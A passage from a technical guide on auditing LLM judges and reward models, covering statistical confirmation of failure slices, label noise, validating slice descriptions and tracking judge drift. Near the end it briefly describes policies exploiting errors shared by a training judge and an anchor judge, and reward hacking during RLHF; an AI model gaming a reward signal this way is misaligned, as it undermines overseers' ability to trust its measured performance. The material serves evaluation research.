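A p-value doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong on a slice, so the report should also give the error rate on the confirmation split with an interval. If the judge is wrong on 32 of 92 items, the error rate is 35%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 45%. If the investigator tests ten slices and wants at least a 95% chance that all ten intervals contain the true error rates, this interval widens to about 22% to 49%. The estimate should exclude the discovery split.

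The confirmed rate can still be somewhat too high, because it comes from the same labels that decided whether the slice passed. Suppose a slice's true error rate is 30% and it needs 29 errors among 92 items to pass. It will pass about 42% of the time, and when it does, its measured rate will average about 34%. Siegl and colleagues set aside a quarter of each dataset to evaluate the groups after the significance tests. An investigator with too few labels to do this can report the rates of all the tested slices, including those that failed.

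*Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) cites earlier researchers who concluded that significance tests can't remove all false discoveries, because some random subsets will always show large effects. Checking whether errors become more likely as items match the proposed failure more strongly can provide further evidence. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image models, scores the strength of each item's match to make this check, and one version requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. For a judge, an investigator could compare error rates between confirmation items near a cluster's centre and those near its edge. The check doesn't apply to slices with all-or-nothing membership, such as the citation judge's entry types.

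### When the data cannot be split

An even split leaves half the data for finding slices and half for testing them. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) notes that splitting is possible only with enough observations. A slice that makes up 1% of 2,000 items has 20 members, so about 10 would remain for the test.

Selective inference tests a result on the same data that produced it, without splitting the data, and accounts for the selection when calculating the p-value. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) develops such a test for whether two clusters have different true means, for example whether two clusters of cells are different cell types. The test applies to clusters formed by starting with single items and repeatedly merging the two most similar groups.

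They first showed that an ordinary test performs badly when the clusters it compares were found in the same data. They generated 100 points from a single bell-shaped cloud, divided them into three clusters and tested whether two of the clusters had different means. All the points came from one group, but clustering cuts the cloud into neighbouring pieces, whose averages naturally differ. Over 2,000 such datasets, the p-values were far too small. Splitting the data did not help, because they had to assign the held-out points to clusters using the same coordinates whose means they then tested.

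This is the same circularity as in the Domino example. It doesn't affect error rates if the frozen rule ignores the reference labels, because the new errors then don't influence which items join the slice. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) repeats the warning that splitting does not easily solve the problem, but it also concerns tests of the clustered features themselves.

The p-value of Gao and colleagues compares the observed distance between two cluster means only with distances that would have led to the same clusters:

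$$p = P\big(\text{distance} \ge \text{observed distance} \,\big|\, \text{the algorithm returns these two clusters}\big).$$

To calculate it, they imagine pushing the two clusters together or pulling them apart, and find the distances at which the algorithm would still return them. In one example, the observed distance is 4 and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. They also condition on some other aspects of the data, which makes the calculation possible but can make real differences harder to detect.

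For an illustration, take two clusters of 30 points in two dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each direction. If the true means are equal, the ordinary p-value for a distance $d$ is $e^{-7.5d^2}$. At $d = 1.5$ it is about 5 in 100 million. If the algorithm returns these clusters only when the distance is at least 1.4, the p-value becomes

$$e^{-7.5\,(1.5^2 - 1.4^2)} = e^{-2.175} \approx 0.11 .$$

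Nearly all the apparent evidence came from the clustering.

This guarantee has limited value for slice discovery because two clusters of prompts can be distinct groups even if the judge does equally well on both. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) is more relevant, since an investigator could include the error signal as a feature and test it alone. But the theory assumes normally distributed features, whereas a wrong-order signal is always 0 or 1. The test by Gao and colleagues also assumes that all features vary independently and by the same known amount, which is unlikely for text embeddings. Each p-value covers one pair of clusters, so comparing every pair among 50 clusters takes 1,225 tests. The published versions cover only particular clustering algorithms, which don't include Domino's mixture model or Spotlight's search.

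If there is too little data to split, a simpler option is to cluster by embedding alone and test every cluster with a correction for multiple testing, as in the first example. This loses the advantages of a search guided by errors, but the test is valid without assumptions about the embeddings.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose the judge's usual error rate $p_0$ is known to be 20%, and the investigator wants an 80% chance of confirming a slice whose true rate $p_1$ is 35%. The standard approximation for the number of labelled items from the slice is

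$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 .$$

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. This gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.658 + 0.401}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 50 .$$

If the investigator tests ten slices with a Bonferroni correction, the significance level for each test falls to 0.5% and $z_\alpha$ rises to 2.576. Each slice then needs 92 labels. The required number of labels grows quickly as failures become milder.

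| True error rate in the slice | Labels for one slice | Labels for each of ten slices |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 419 | 779 |
| 30% | 109 | 201 |
| 35% | 50 | 92 |
| 50% | 13 | 24 |

The formula slightly overstates the test's power for small samples because errors come in whole numbers. With 50 labels, an exact test requires 16 errors, and a slice with a true rate of 35% reaches that number 72% of the time.

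If a slice makes up 1% of traffic and people label items at random, they need to label about 5,000 items to get 50 from the slice, and about 9,200 to get 92. Most evaluations of judges collect far fewer labels.

Targeted sampling avoids most of this labelling. The frozen rule needs no reference labels, so an investigator can use it to find the members of each slice in a large unlabelled log, then have people label a random sample of them. A log of 9,200 items contains about 92 members of each 1% slice. Labelling only these takes 920 labels for ten separate slices, a tenth of the number for random sampling, and a single slice tested alone needs 50 labels instead of 5,000. For a slice defined by a description, the language-model method in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) can collect the matching items. The investigator has to choose among the members at random, because picking those that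 look suspicious would bring the selection problem back. A targeted sample also over-represents the slices, so any estimate of the judge's overall error rate has to weight each slice by its share of traffic.

Labelling in two stages can reduce the number of labels further. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses a two-stage approach for models that fail only occasionally on a given prompt. After a few generations per prompt, a predictor selects which of the prompts without observed failures to sample more. On the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, this concentrated the extra sampling on prompts with hidden failures. For slices, an investigator could label 20 items in each of ten slices, then test only the four with the highest error rates. With a correction for four tests, each of those slices needs 75 new labels, so the total is $200 + 300 = 500$ labels instead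 of 920. The first 20 labels from each slice can't count in the final test because they were used to select the slices. A first stage this small will also sometimes miss a real failure, since a slice with a 35% error rate has, on average, only three more errors among 20 items than an ordinary slice.

### Rerunning the search on shuffled errors

To measure how high the worst slice's error rate can get by chance, the investigator can shuffle the errors at random among the items, leaving the prompts, responses and embeddings unchanged. The judge's total number of errors stays the same, but the errors are no longer related to content. The investigator then reruns the whole search, records the worst slice's error rate, and repeats the shuffle and search many times.

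In the example with 50 clusters, the worst cluster after shuffling has 14 errors on average and 17 or more in about 5% of shuffles, so a real cluster would need at least 17 errors to stand out. This matches the Bonferroni threshold calculated above, but shuffling also works when no formula is available. For example, if a method that uses the errors to find slices reports 90% error rates on shuffled data, a slice with a 92% error rate on the real data is unremarkable.

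*Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) applies the same idea to medical data. It ran its search 1,000 times on data without real subgroups and fitted a normal distribution to the scores of the subgroups it found. For one group of surgical patients, these scores had a mean of 16.9 and a standard deviation of 2.77. A subgroup found in the actual patient data would therefore need a score above about 21.5 to exceed 95% of the scores that the search produces from noise.

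For Domino, the investigator should shuffle labels and predictions as pairs, because shuffling them separately would change the number of errors. If the judge is already known to do worse in Polish, shuffling within each language preserves that difference, so the check shows whether the search has found anything beyond it.

The check should also include the confirmation step. If the pipeline works as intended and uses Bonferroni at 5%, it should confirm any slices in no more than about 10 of 200 shuffled runs. A much higher count suggests a leak, such as a membership rule that uses the reference label.

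### Planting a known failure

Shuffling shows how often the pipeline reports failures that don't exist, but not how often it misses real ones. To measure that, the investigator creates a failure and checks whether the search recovers it.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) created the failures in the SpotCheck benchmark by mislabelling training images that had a chosen combination of features, such as a square and a circle together. They then checked that the trained classifier was almost always wrong on that combination and 99% accurate on everything else. Because they knew every failure, they could calculate the false discovery rate, which is the share of discovered slices that match no known failure. This rate can't be calculated on ordinary data, where an unmatched slice may be a real failure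 that nobody has identified.

Changing a judge's recorded verdicts takes much less compute than retraining the judge. To plant a failure that raises the error rate in a chosen slice from 20% to 35%, the investigator reverses 18.75% of the correct verdicts in it, since $0.1875 \times 80\% = 15\%$. If the investigator shuffles all the errors before planting the failure, the planted slice is the only real one in the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues do the same with simulated classifiers whose other errors are random.

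The planted failure should have a realistic size and strength. SpotCheck's classifiers failed on nearly every image in a planted slice, and the error rate in d'Eon and colleagues' test was almost as high. Success in such tests is weak evidence that a method would find a slice with a 35% error rate. Similarly, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted only biases involving attributes that are easy to see.

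The choice of error signal can determine whether a search finds a slice with a high error rate. Siegl and colleagues reversed a classifier's predictions for 54 people in a set of census records, which lowered the AUC for that group from 0.90 to 0.10. Their full search ranked this group first when it used AUC. When it used two other measures of ranking quality, none of the ten groups returned had an overlap with this group above 0.1, where 1 means identical membership. Both of those measures depend on the balance of classes, and one also favours large groups.

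Precision-at-10 checks only ten items, so Konforti and colleagues add a measure of how much of the whole matched slice belongs to the planted group. Plumb and colleagues also measure how much of the planted group the search covers, and they let several returned slices cover it together. For example, a user can combine "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" into "zebras".

Repeating the test with many planted slices gives a recovery rate for each slice size and error rate. These recovery rates are also needed to interpret a search that finds nothing. If the pipeline recovers only 2 of 20 planted slices that each make up 1% of the data and have a 35% error rate, finding nothing in the real data is little evidence that the judge has no such failures.

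### Stability across seeds, settings and embeddings

Most clustering methods start from random values, and the investigator also chooses the number of clusters and the embedding. If a slice appears in only one run out of twenty, its boundary probably depends on that run's starting values or settings. To compare slices from two runs, the investigator can apply both frozen rules to the same unlabelled items and divide the number of items in both slices by the number in at least one. Two slices of 40 items that share 30 have an overlap of $30/50 = 0.6$.

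This overlap can be misleading when the number of clusters changes. Going from 50 clusters to 100 may split a slice of 40 items into two halves, each with an overlap of only 0.5 with the original even though it lies entirely inside it. It is then better to check whether the smaller slices together cover the larger one.

Repeating the search with a different embedding is a harsher test, because the choice of embedding affects which slices are found. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' simulated settings on photographs, Domino's mean precision-at-10 was 0.57 with CLIP embeddings, about 0.48 with embeddings from another trained image network and about 0.34 with embeddings from an untrained one. A slice that appears with only one embedding may still be real. For instance, a failure on condescending answers may show up only with an embedding that represents tone.

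Stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every run uses the same labels. The cluster with 14 chance errors in the first example will appear again under a new seed, since the same 14 errors are in the data. Only new labels can show that the error rate is real. Stability mainly shows whether the slice has a definite boundary, so it is more useful for choosing which slices to take to the confirmation split.

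Each additional setting also gives the search another chance to find a high-error slice. Five seeds, four cluster counts and three embeddings make 60 runs. If the investigator takes the worst slice from all of them, the shuffled-error check has to repeat all 60 runs for every shuffle.

### Related prompts on both sides of the split

Evaluation data often contain several responses to one prompt, reworded versions of one question, or prompts made from one template. A random split puts some of these related examples in the discovery split and others in the confirmation split, so the confirmation data are no longer new. If the reference answer to one maths question is wrong, the judge will seem to fail on that question in both splits, and an investigator could mistake this for a failure on a whole type of question. The Hogwarts pattern in the UNMASK results may have replicated for a similar reason.

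The investigator should split the data by prompt, keeping reworded versions of a prompt in the same split, along with prompts from the same template. Embeddings can help find near-duplicates that have no shared identifier.

Related items also contain less information than as many unrelated ones, even if they are all in the confirmation split. The formula that Kohli used for judges with shared errors applies here too, with the labelled items of one prompt in place of the judges. If the errors on four items from one prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the four count as 1.6 independent items. At that rate, 92 labels count as about 37, and matching 92 independent labels takes 230. Labelling one item from each of 92 prompts takes far less labelling. If the investigator has to use several items per prompt, the shuffled-error check should move all the errors of a prompt together. Shuffling them individually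 would break up the groups of related errors and understate how extreme the pipeline's results from noise can be.

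## Testing whether a slice means what its description says

A confirmation test on new data shows that the judge often fails on items chosen by a rule, such as closeness to a cluster's centre. Developers usually act on a description instead. They read some of the items, call the slice "medical questions", and then collect more training data on medical questions or send them to human reviewers. If the description covers different items from the rule, the confirmed error rate doesn't apply to the items described.

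### How often people describe a failure correctly

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people who look at a discovered slice describe a group on which the model actually does badly. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot returned four slices each, and the researchers made four baseline groups from randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 groups.

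The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, with the errors marked, and didn't know which method had produced which group. For each group, the participant wrote one description of where the model fails and selected the photographs that matched it. Three people described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

To check a description, the researchers ranked photographs of the same object by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to the object's name. They found at least 15 matches for 136 descriptions, and 51% of those descriptions were correct.

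| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions of Domino slices fitted as many photographs as descriptions of PlaneSpot slices, and among these descriptions, the number of photographs that fitted was not significantly related to whether the description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. A theme shared by most items in a slice is therefore little evidence that the model fails on that theme.

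People also saw different themes in the same photographs. All three participants wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found the matching photographs. Only 37% of descriptions counted as correct when they compared accuracy with all photographs of the object, but 68% did when they also changed the CLIP search. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and the network recognised 88% of these for broccoli but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. With 15 matches, an accuracy near 70% also has a standard error of about 12 points, so some descriptions will be misjudged by chance. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, since Domino came first and random errors last under all three versions.

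### The complete slice

Johnson and colleagues suspect that coherent slices mislead because the methods select for high error rates, and so can group a concept's failures and leave out its successes. The remedy is to measure the error rate on the complete slice, meaning every item that fits the description, including those the judge scored correctly.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 200 of 2,000 pairs. A search returns a cluster of 40 pairs with 24 errors. Of these 40 pairs, 36 have medical prompts, including all 24 with errors.

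| Group | Pairs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All medical prompts | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Medical prompts outside the cluster | 264 | 6 | 2% |
| Medical prompts about drug doses | 44 | 25 | 57% |
| All pairs | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

The description "medical questions" fits 90% of the cluster, but the judge does no worse on medical questions than on anything else. Reviewing all 300 medical questions would catch 30 errors, the same as reviewing 300 random pairs, while reviewing just the 44 prompts about doses would catch 25.

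If the cluster covers the part of the embedding space that contains questions about doses, its 60% error rate will recur on new data, so the confirmation test would succeed even though the description is wrong.

The error rate on the complete slice can show that a description is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. "Paracetamol doses for infants" might also have an error rate of 57%, yet leave out most of the failures. To check for both problems, an investigator can assign new items to the cluster using its frozen rule. If the judge has an ordinary error rate on items that fit the description but fall outside the cluster, the description is probably too broad. If the judge also fails often on items in the cluster that don't fit the description, it is too narrow. A description that passes both checks only identifies where the judge fails, and finding the cause requires testing the judge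 on edited responses.

### Collecting the complete slice with a language model

Finding every matching item by hand is slow, and keyword searches miss many. In a set of test comments about hotels, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the comments about location. A longer list of phrases, which researchers wrote after reading 30% of the comments, found 65%.

SemSlicer, the tool presented in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, uses a language model to check every item against a slice's description. It first turns the description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to location?", which a person or a language model can revise. It then clusters the texts and takes one from each cluster to get eight varied examples. A strong model, GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments, labels them. If too few belong to the slice, SemSlicer can generate some that do, though this lowered accuracy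 on average. A smaller, cheaper model, Flan-T5-XXL, then uses the question and the labeled examples to answer yes or no for each item.

The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members in four text datasets. The costs in the table are for finding one slice among 6,000 online comments.

| Setup | Average F1 score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63% | $0.26 |
| Question and eight labelled examples | 72% | $1.69 |
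| The same, with a person editing the question | 76% | $9.56 |

Crowd workers would cost an estimated $432 for the same job. Both language models are several generations old, so current ones may well do better.

Accuracy varied widely between slices. With a person editing the question, the F1 score was 95% for test sentences about Muslims but only 11% for online comments that mention men. Some of the apparent mistakes came from gaps in the reference data. The researchers read 40 comments that, according to the reference data, SemSlicer had wrongly included in four of its least precise slices. They concluded that 24 of them belonged, such as comments about "church" or "scripture" in the slice on Christians.

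One user asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained gendered pronouns, then realised that the interesting texts were about power imbalances. Seeing the complete slice can help improve its description, but a description revised after seeing where the judge failed needs to be tested again on fresh data.

### What labelling errors do to the estimate

If the language model includes items that don't belong, the measured error rate is a mixture:

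$$e_{\text{measured}} = \pi\, e_{\text{slice}} + (1-\pi)\, e_{\text{other}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of selected items that do belong, $e_{\text{slice}}$ is the judge's error rate on the slice, and $e_{\text{other}}$ is its error rate on the wrongly included items.

When a language model selects the items that fit a description, the items it wrongly includes dilute the measured error rate most for rare slices. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items belong to a slice, and the judge is wrong on 40% of them and on 10% of the rest. The language model finds 90 of the 100 but also selects 2% of the other 9,900, which adds 198 items. Only 31% of its selection belongs to the slice, so the measured error rate is about 19%, which is 9 points above the rate for the rest instead of 30.

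The same dilution appears in the SemSlicer experiments. A toxicity classifier was right on 93.5% of all comments and on 82.8% of those that mention gay people. On SemSlicer's version of that slice, its accuracy was 87.8%, so the gap looked about half as large. Seven of the 26 slices had significantly low accuracy, and SemSlicer's versions of all seven still did too. SemSlicer also produced one false alarm, on hate speech tests about gay people, where accuracy was 70.6% on the true slice and 63.8% on SemSlicer's version. Ordinary dilution can't explain this drop, because it would have moved accuracy toward the 69.4% average for all the hate speech tests. SemSlicer may have included tests about trans people, on which accuracy was 53.3%.

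If the language model's misses are unrelated to the judge's errors, the items it finds are still a fair sample for estimating the error rate. But the language model may overlook the same items that confuse the judge. Suppose the judge is right on 60 items in a slice and wrong on 40. If the language model finds 54 of the 60 but only 20 of the 40, the measured error rate is 27% instead of 40%.

People can correct the first kind of mistake by checking every selected item, which in the example means reading 288 items instead of 10,000. The second kind is harder to correct because only 10 of the 9,712 rejected items belong to the slice, and a random sample of the rejected items would probably miss them all. Sampling the rejected items closest to the slice in an embedding would be more useful.

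### Blind checks of a description

A description is only useful if other people can apply it. Johnson and colleagues told participants that another person should be able to read a description and quickly decide whether a new image belongs. They gave "small tennis rackets" as a bad example, because it's unclear which rackets count as small. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers required that a person be in the picture and that either the person or the giraffe be holding food. They labelled the images without knowing which method had led to a description or how often the model was wrong on them.

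They did look at the images the participant had selected, so they didn't have to rely on the description alone. A stricter check gives a second reader only the description and a shuffled set of new items, say 30 from inside the slice and 30 from just outside it. The reader sorts them without seeing the judge's verdicts, the reference labels or which items belong to the slice. The items from outside need to be similar to those inside, since anyone can tell a medical question from a request for a poem.

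If two readers sort the items differently, the description is too vague. If they agree and both accept 20 of the 30 items from outside the slice, the description is clear but too broad.

Hiding the verdicts matters because readers who can see them may include a borderline item just because the judge got it wrong. Suppose 40 items clearly fit a description and 40 are borderline, and the judge has an error rate of 20% in each group. A reader who includes all 8 borderline items the judge got wrong, but only 8 of the 32 it got right, gets 16 errors among 56 items, or 29%. A language model that sorts the items should not see the verdicts either.

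### When the reference label is wrong

A slice can pass all these tests because its reference labels are wrong, even though the judge does nothing unusual on it.

Suppose each item has two possible verdicts, the judge is wrong with probability $e$, the label is wrong with probability $r$, and the two kinds of error are independent. The judge and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the observed disagreement is

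$$d = e(1-r) + r(1-e) = e + r - 2er .$$

With $e = 10\%$, disagreement is 14% in a group where $r = 5\%$ and 34% in a group where $r = 30\%$. A search would return the second group as a slice where the judge fails, although the judge is equally accurate on both.

Solving the formula for the judge's error rate gives $e = (d-r)/(1-2r)$, but when labels are poor, the result is sensitive to the assumed label error. For $d = 34\%$, an assumed label error of 30% gives $e = 10\%$, while 25% gives 18%. The judge's errors and the label errors may also be related, since a misleading response can fool both the judge and the annotator, making them agree on a wrong verdict. With a judge error rate of 10% and a label error rate of 30%, disagreement falls to 20% if every judge error coincides with a label error, and rises to 40% if none does.

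A second annotator makes it possible to check without knowing $r$. Two people who each err independently at rate $r$ disagree on $2r(1-r)$ of the items. Subtracting this from the disagreement between the judge and one person gives

$$(e + r - 2er) - 2r(1-r) = (e-r)(1-2r).$$

When $r$ is below one half, the judge disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other only if it makes more errors than they do. In the slice with poor labels, people disagree with each other on 42% of items and with the judge on 34%, so the judge is more accurate than they are.

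Two studies of how models respond to pressure from users used Cohen's kappa to compare the judge with people in this way. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the labels from the first expert or the judge. On the hardest question, how the model had changed its claim, kappa was 0.54 between the experts and 0.52 between the judge and an expert. The judge's kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers counted only whether the model had kept or dropped its claim, so most of the difficulty seems to come from fine distinctions between categories.

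*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports kappas of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge, and concludes that the main problem is ambiguous labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, since the two people labeled only 30 items in common, which gives their kappa a margin of error of about 0.3. Similar overall kappas could also hide a slice on which the judge does much worse than people, so an investigator should compare them within each slice.

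### Relabelling without seeing the verdict

Relabeling the slice can show whether the judge or the original label is wrong. Several annotators relabel it independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the old label, and their majority label becomes the new reference. The table uses the formula above and assumes that annotators err independently.

| Slice | Judge error | Error of one annotator | Disagreement with one annotator | With a majority of three | With a majority of five |
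|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 5% | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Judge fails | 32% | 5% | 34% | 32% | 32% |
| Labels unreliable | 10% | 30% | 34% | 27% | 23% |

With one label per item, the last two slices look the same. With five labels per item, disagreement stays the same in the slice where the judge fails and drops by about a third in the slice where the labels were unreliable. It stays above 10% there because the majority vote of five annotators who each err 30% of the time is still wrong on 16% of items.

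Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used blind relabelling to find out why JEV scored poorly as a judge. JEV is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It scored about 12 points below GPT-6 Astra on the difficult pairs of JudgeBench. On the 69 pairs in their audit where at least one of the two judges disagreed with the benchmark's label, blinded human adjudication agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. JEV's low score therefore came mostly from its errors rather than from wrong labels.

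A review that isn't blind can test whether annotators find the judge's label acceptable, but an acceptable label need not be the best one. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations, annotators looked again at the items where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasons. They accepted the label in many cases, though the reasons may have persuaded them. The study sensibly treats this result only as a description of ambiguous cases.

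Relabelling only the disagreements also makes the judge look more accurate than it is. With $e = 10\%$ and $r = 30\%$, the judge and the label are both wrong on 3% of items, and nobody reviews these because the two agree. Even a perfect review of the disagreements would therefore find a judge error rate of 7% instead of 10%. The annotators should also get a random sample of the items on which the judge and the label agreed, mixed in with the disagreements.

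Majority votes can't settle a disagreement over rules. Rao and Callison-Burch's citation judge didn't apply the annotator's rule about related entry types, so five annotators using that rule would all have disagreed with the judge. A better test is to add the missing rule to the judge's prompt and see whether the disagreement disappears.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clearer rules help people too. They repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers, all following the same written instructions. Clarifying vague instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, but they agreed with the coders less on texts where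 the coders disagreed. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because when three coders split on a yes-or-no question, a model can agree with at most two of them. But the models also disagreed more with one another on these texts, which this limit doesn't explain.

A search for disagreement will therefore tend to collect ambiguous items. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among language models to choose which texts people should review. This finds unclear cases with little effort, but it would miss those that the models all misread in the same way.

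### When more than one rating is defensible

So far we have assumed that each item has one correct verdict, even if annotators sometimes miss it. But for properties such as toxicity or helpfulness, careful people may consider two verdicts reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three reasons human ratings vary. People may interpret the item differently, make a mistake, or find several answers reasonable and have to pick one. They propose asking annotators for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one.

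Suppose a slice has 100 borderline comments. On 60, every annotator considers both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable but picks "not toxic" when forced to choose. The judge picks "toxic" on all 60. On the other 40, only one answer is reasonable, and the judge gets 4 wrong. The judge therefore disagrees with the forced choices on 64% of the slice, but only 4% of its answers fall outside the response sets, which include every answer annotators consider reasonable.

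This difference can change which judge an evaluator selects. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The judges that scored best against forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the judges selected with response sets.

Response sets can also make a judge look better than it is, because no verdict on a yes-or-no question can be wrong if annotators accept both answers. In the example, the 4 errors are 4% of the slice but 10% of the 40 comments the judge could have gotten wrong, and a report should give both figures. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend including items with high annotator disagreement when testing a judge. Marking these items as ambiguous, instead of deleting them, lets a search use ambiguity as another field.

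The 60 ambiguous comments still matter to anyone using the judge to estimate how much of a policy's output is toxic, because the judge counts all of them and people would count none. Someone has to decide how to treat ambiguous comments and write that decision into the instructions for both the judge and the annotators, since more labels won't resolve the disagreement.

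## Tracking slices as the judge or the policy changes

Developers often train the policy further, rewrite the judge's prompt or move to a newer model, and a company hosting the judge may update it without notice. If the error rate rises, either the judge has changed or the policy has started to write outputs that the same judge scores incorrectly. A developer might restore the old judge in the first case and retrain the judge on newer outputs in the second.

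### Rescoring a stored set

To tell a change in the judge from a change in the policy, an investigator keeps a stored set of old outputs with human labels and has the current judge score them again. A change in the policy can't affect outputs that already exist, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes on the stored set, the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) bases a monitoring method on this idea.

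Rescoring alone can still mislead. Suppose a developer replaces the judge while the policy is in training, and the error rates are as follows.

| | Old policy's outputs | New policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 10% | 16% |
| New judge | 11% | 12% |

Each judge normally scores only outputs produced while it is in use, so the developer sees the error rate rise from 10% to 12%. The old judge would have been wrong on 16% of the new outputs, so replacing it prevented 4 points of error. If the developer compared the two judges only on the stored outputs, the new judge would do 1 point worse and would seem to account for half of the rise. Comparing them on the new outputs requires a frozen anchor judge, which is a judge kept unchanged so that it can score later outputs.

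LLM judges can also score the same item differently on different runs, so investigators have to measure this variation before attributing a change in scores to a new version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight judges scored the same machine learning research proposals. Switching from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 changed 39% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30%, which was 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same version did. Switching from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 changed 37%, but this was only 12 points more than a rerun.

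It is hard to predict whether a change of judge will improve or worsen results. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of hosted judge versions on essay scoring. Agreement, measured by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. The effect also depends on the data. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that moving from the 1.7B to the 32B version of Qwen3 raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of adversarial response pairs, but left it at about 77% on PandaLM, a set of general pairs.

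Zhang and Yang's results for Gemma show why the stored set should be divided into slices. On 220 ordinary proposals, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance. But it was stricter by 0.80 on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the top third. These figures measure changes in scores, not errors, and the changes may well be improvements, since Gemma 3 had scored flawed proposals too highly.

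The stored set should be a random sample of real outputs. On 48 items that Zhang and Yang had selected partly for being clean or flawed, Gemma's shift was 0.30, nearly three times as large as on the ordinary proposals. Private outputs are also safer than public ones, because a judge that has seen an item before may score it differently. The newer Qwen judge recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the older one.

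### When the judge stays the same

A fixed judge can become less accurate because the policy improves. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. Each pair of responses contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. On olympiad-style maths questions, every judge was less accurate on the newer responses.

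Some of the drop could be because a stronger model's wrong answers are harder to spot. Singh, Xu and colleagues therefore also trained judges on the newer responses and compared them with the first judges on the same test pairs. The retrained judges were more accurate in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so part of the problem was outdated training data.

Reward models can also lose accuracy within a single training run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracked two reward models while a policy was trained against them to summarise text, using developers' usual methods. Both started at about the same accuracy, but the 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated much faster than the 2.8-billion-parameter one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no such decline, with the average reward staying 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy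 for all 100 training steps. Both results are averages over all samples, so individual slices may have behaved differently.

A stored set reveals none of this because it contains no new outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less useful than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training data for predicting which reward model would produce the better policy.

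A frozen anchor judge scores the new outputs, but it can't verify its own scores. If it shares errors with the judge used in training, as many judges do, the policy can learn to exploit both, and their scores will rise together. The anchor's scores stay comparable over time only in the sense that the same function produced them. Freezing that function means fixing the model's parameters, the prompt, the sampling settings and the software that runs the model, which is often impossible with hosted judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* could not separate changes in the models from changes in the service that ran them.

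### Splitting a change in average error

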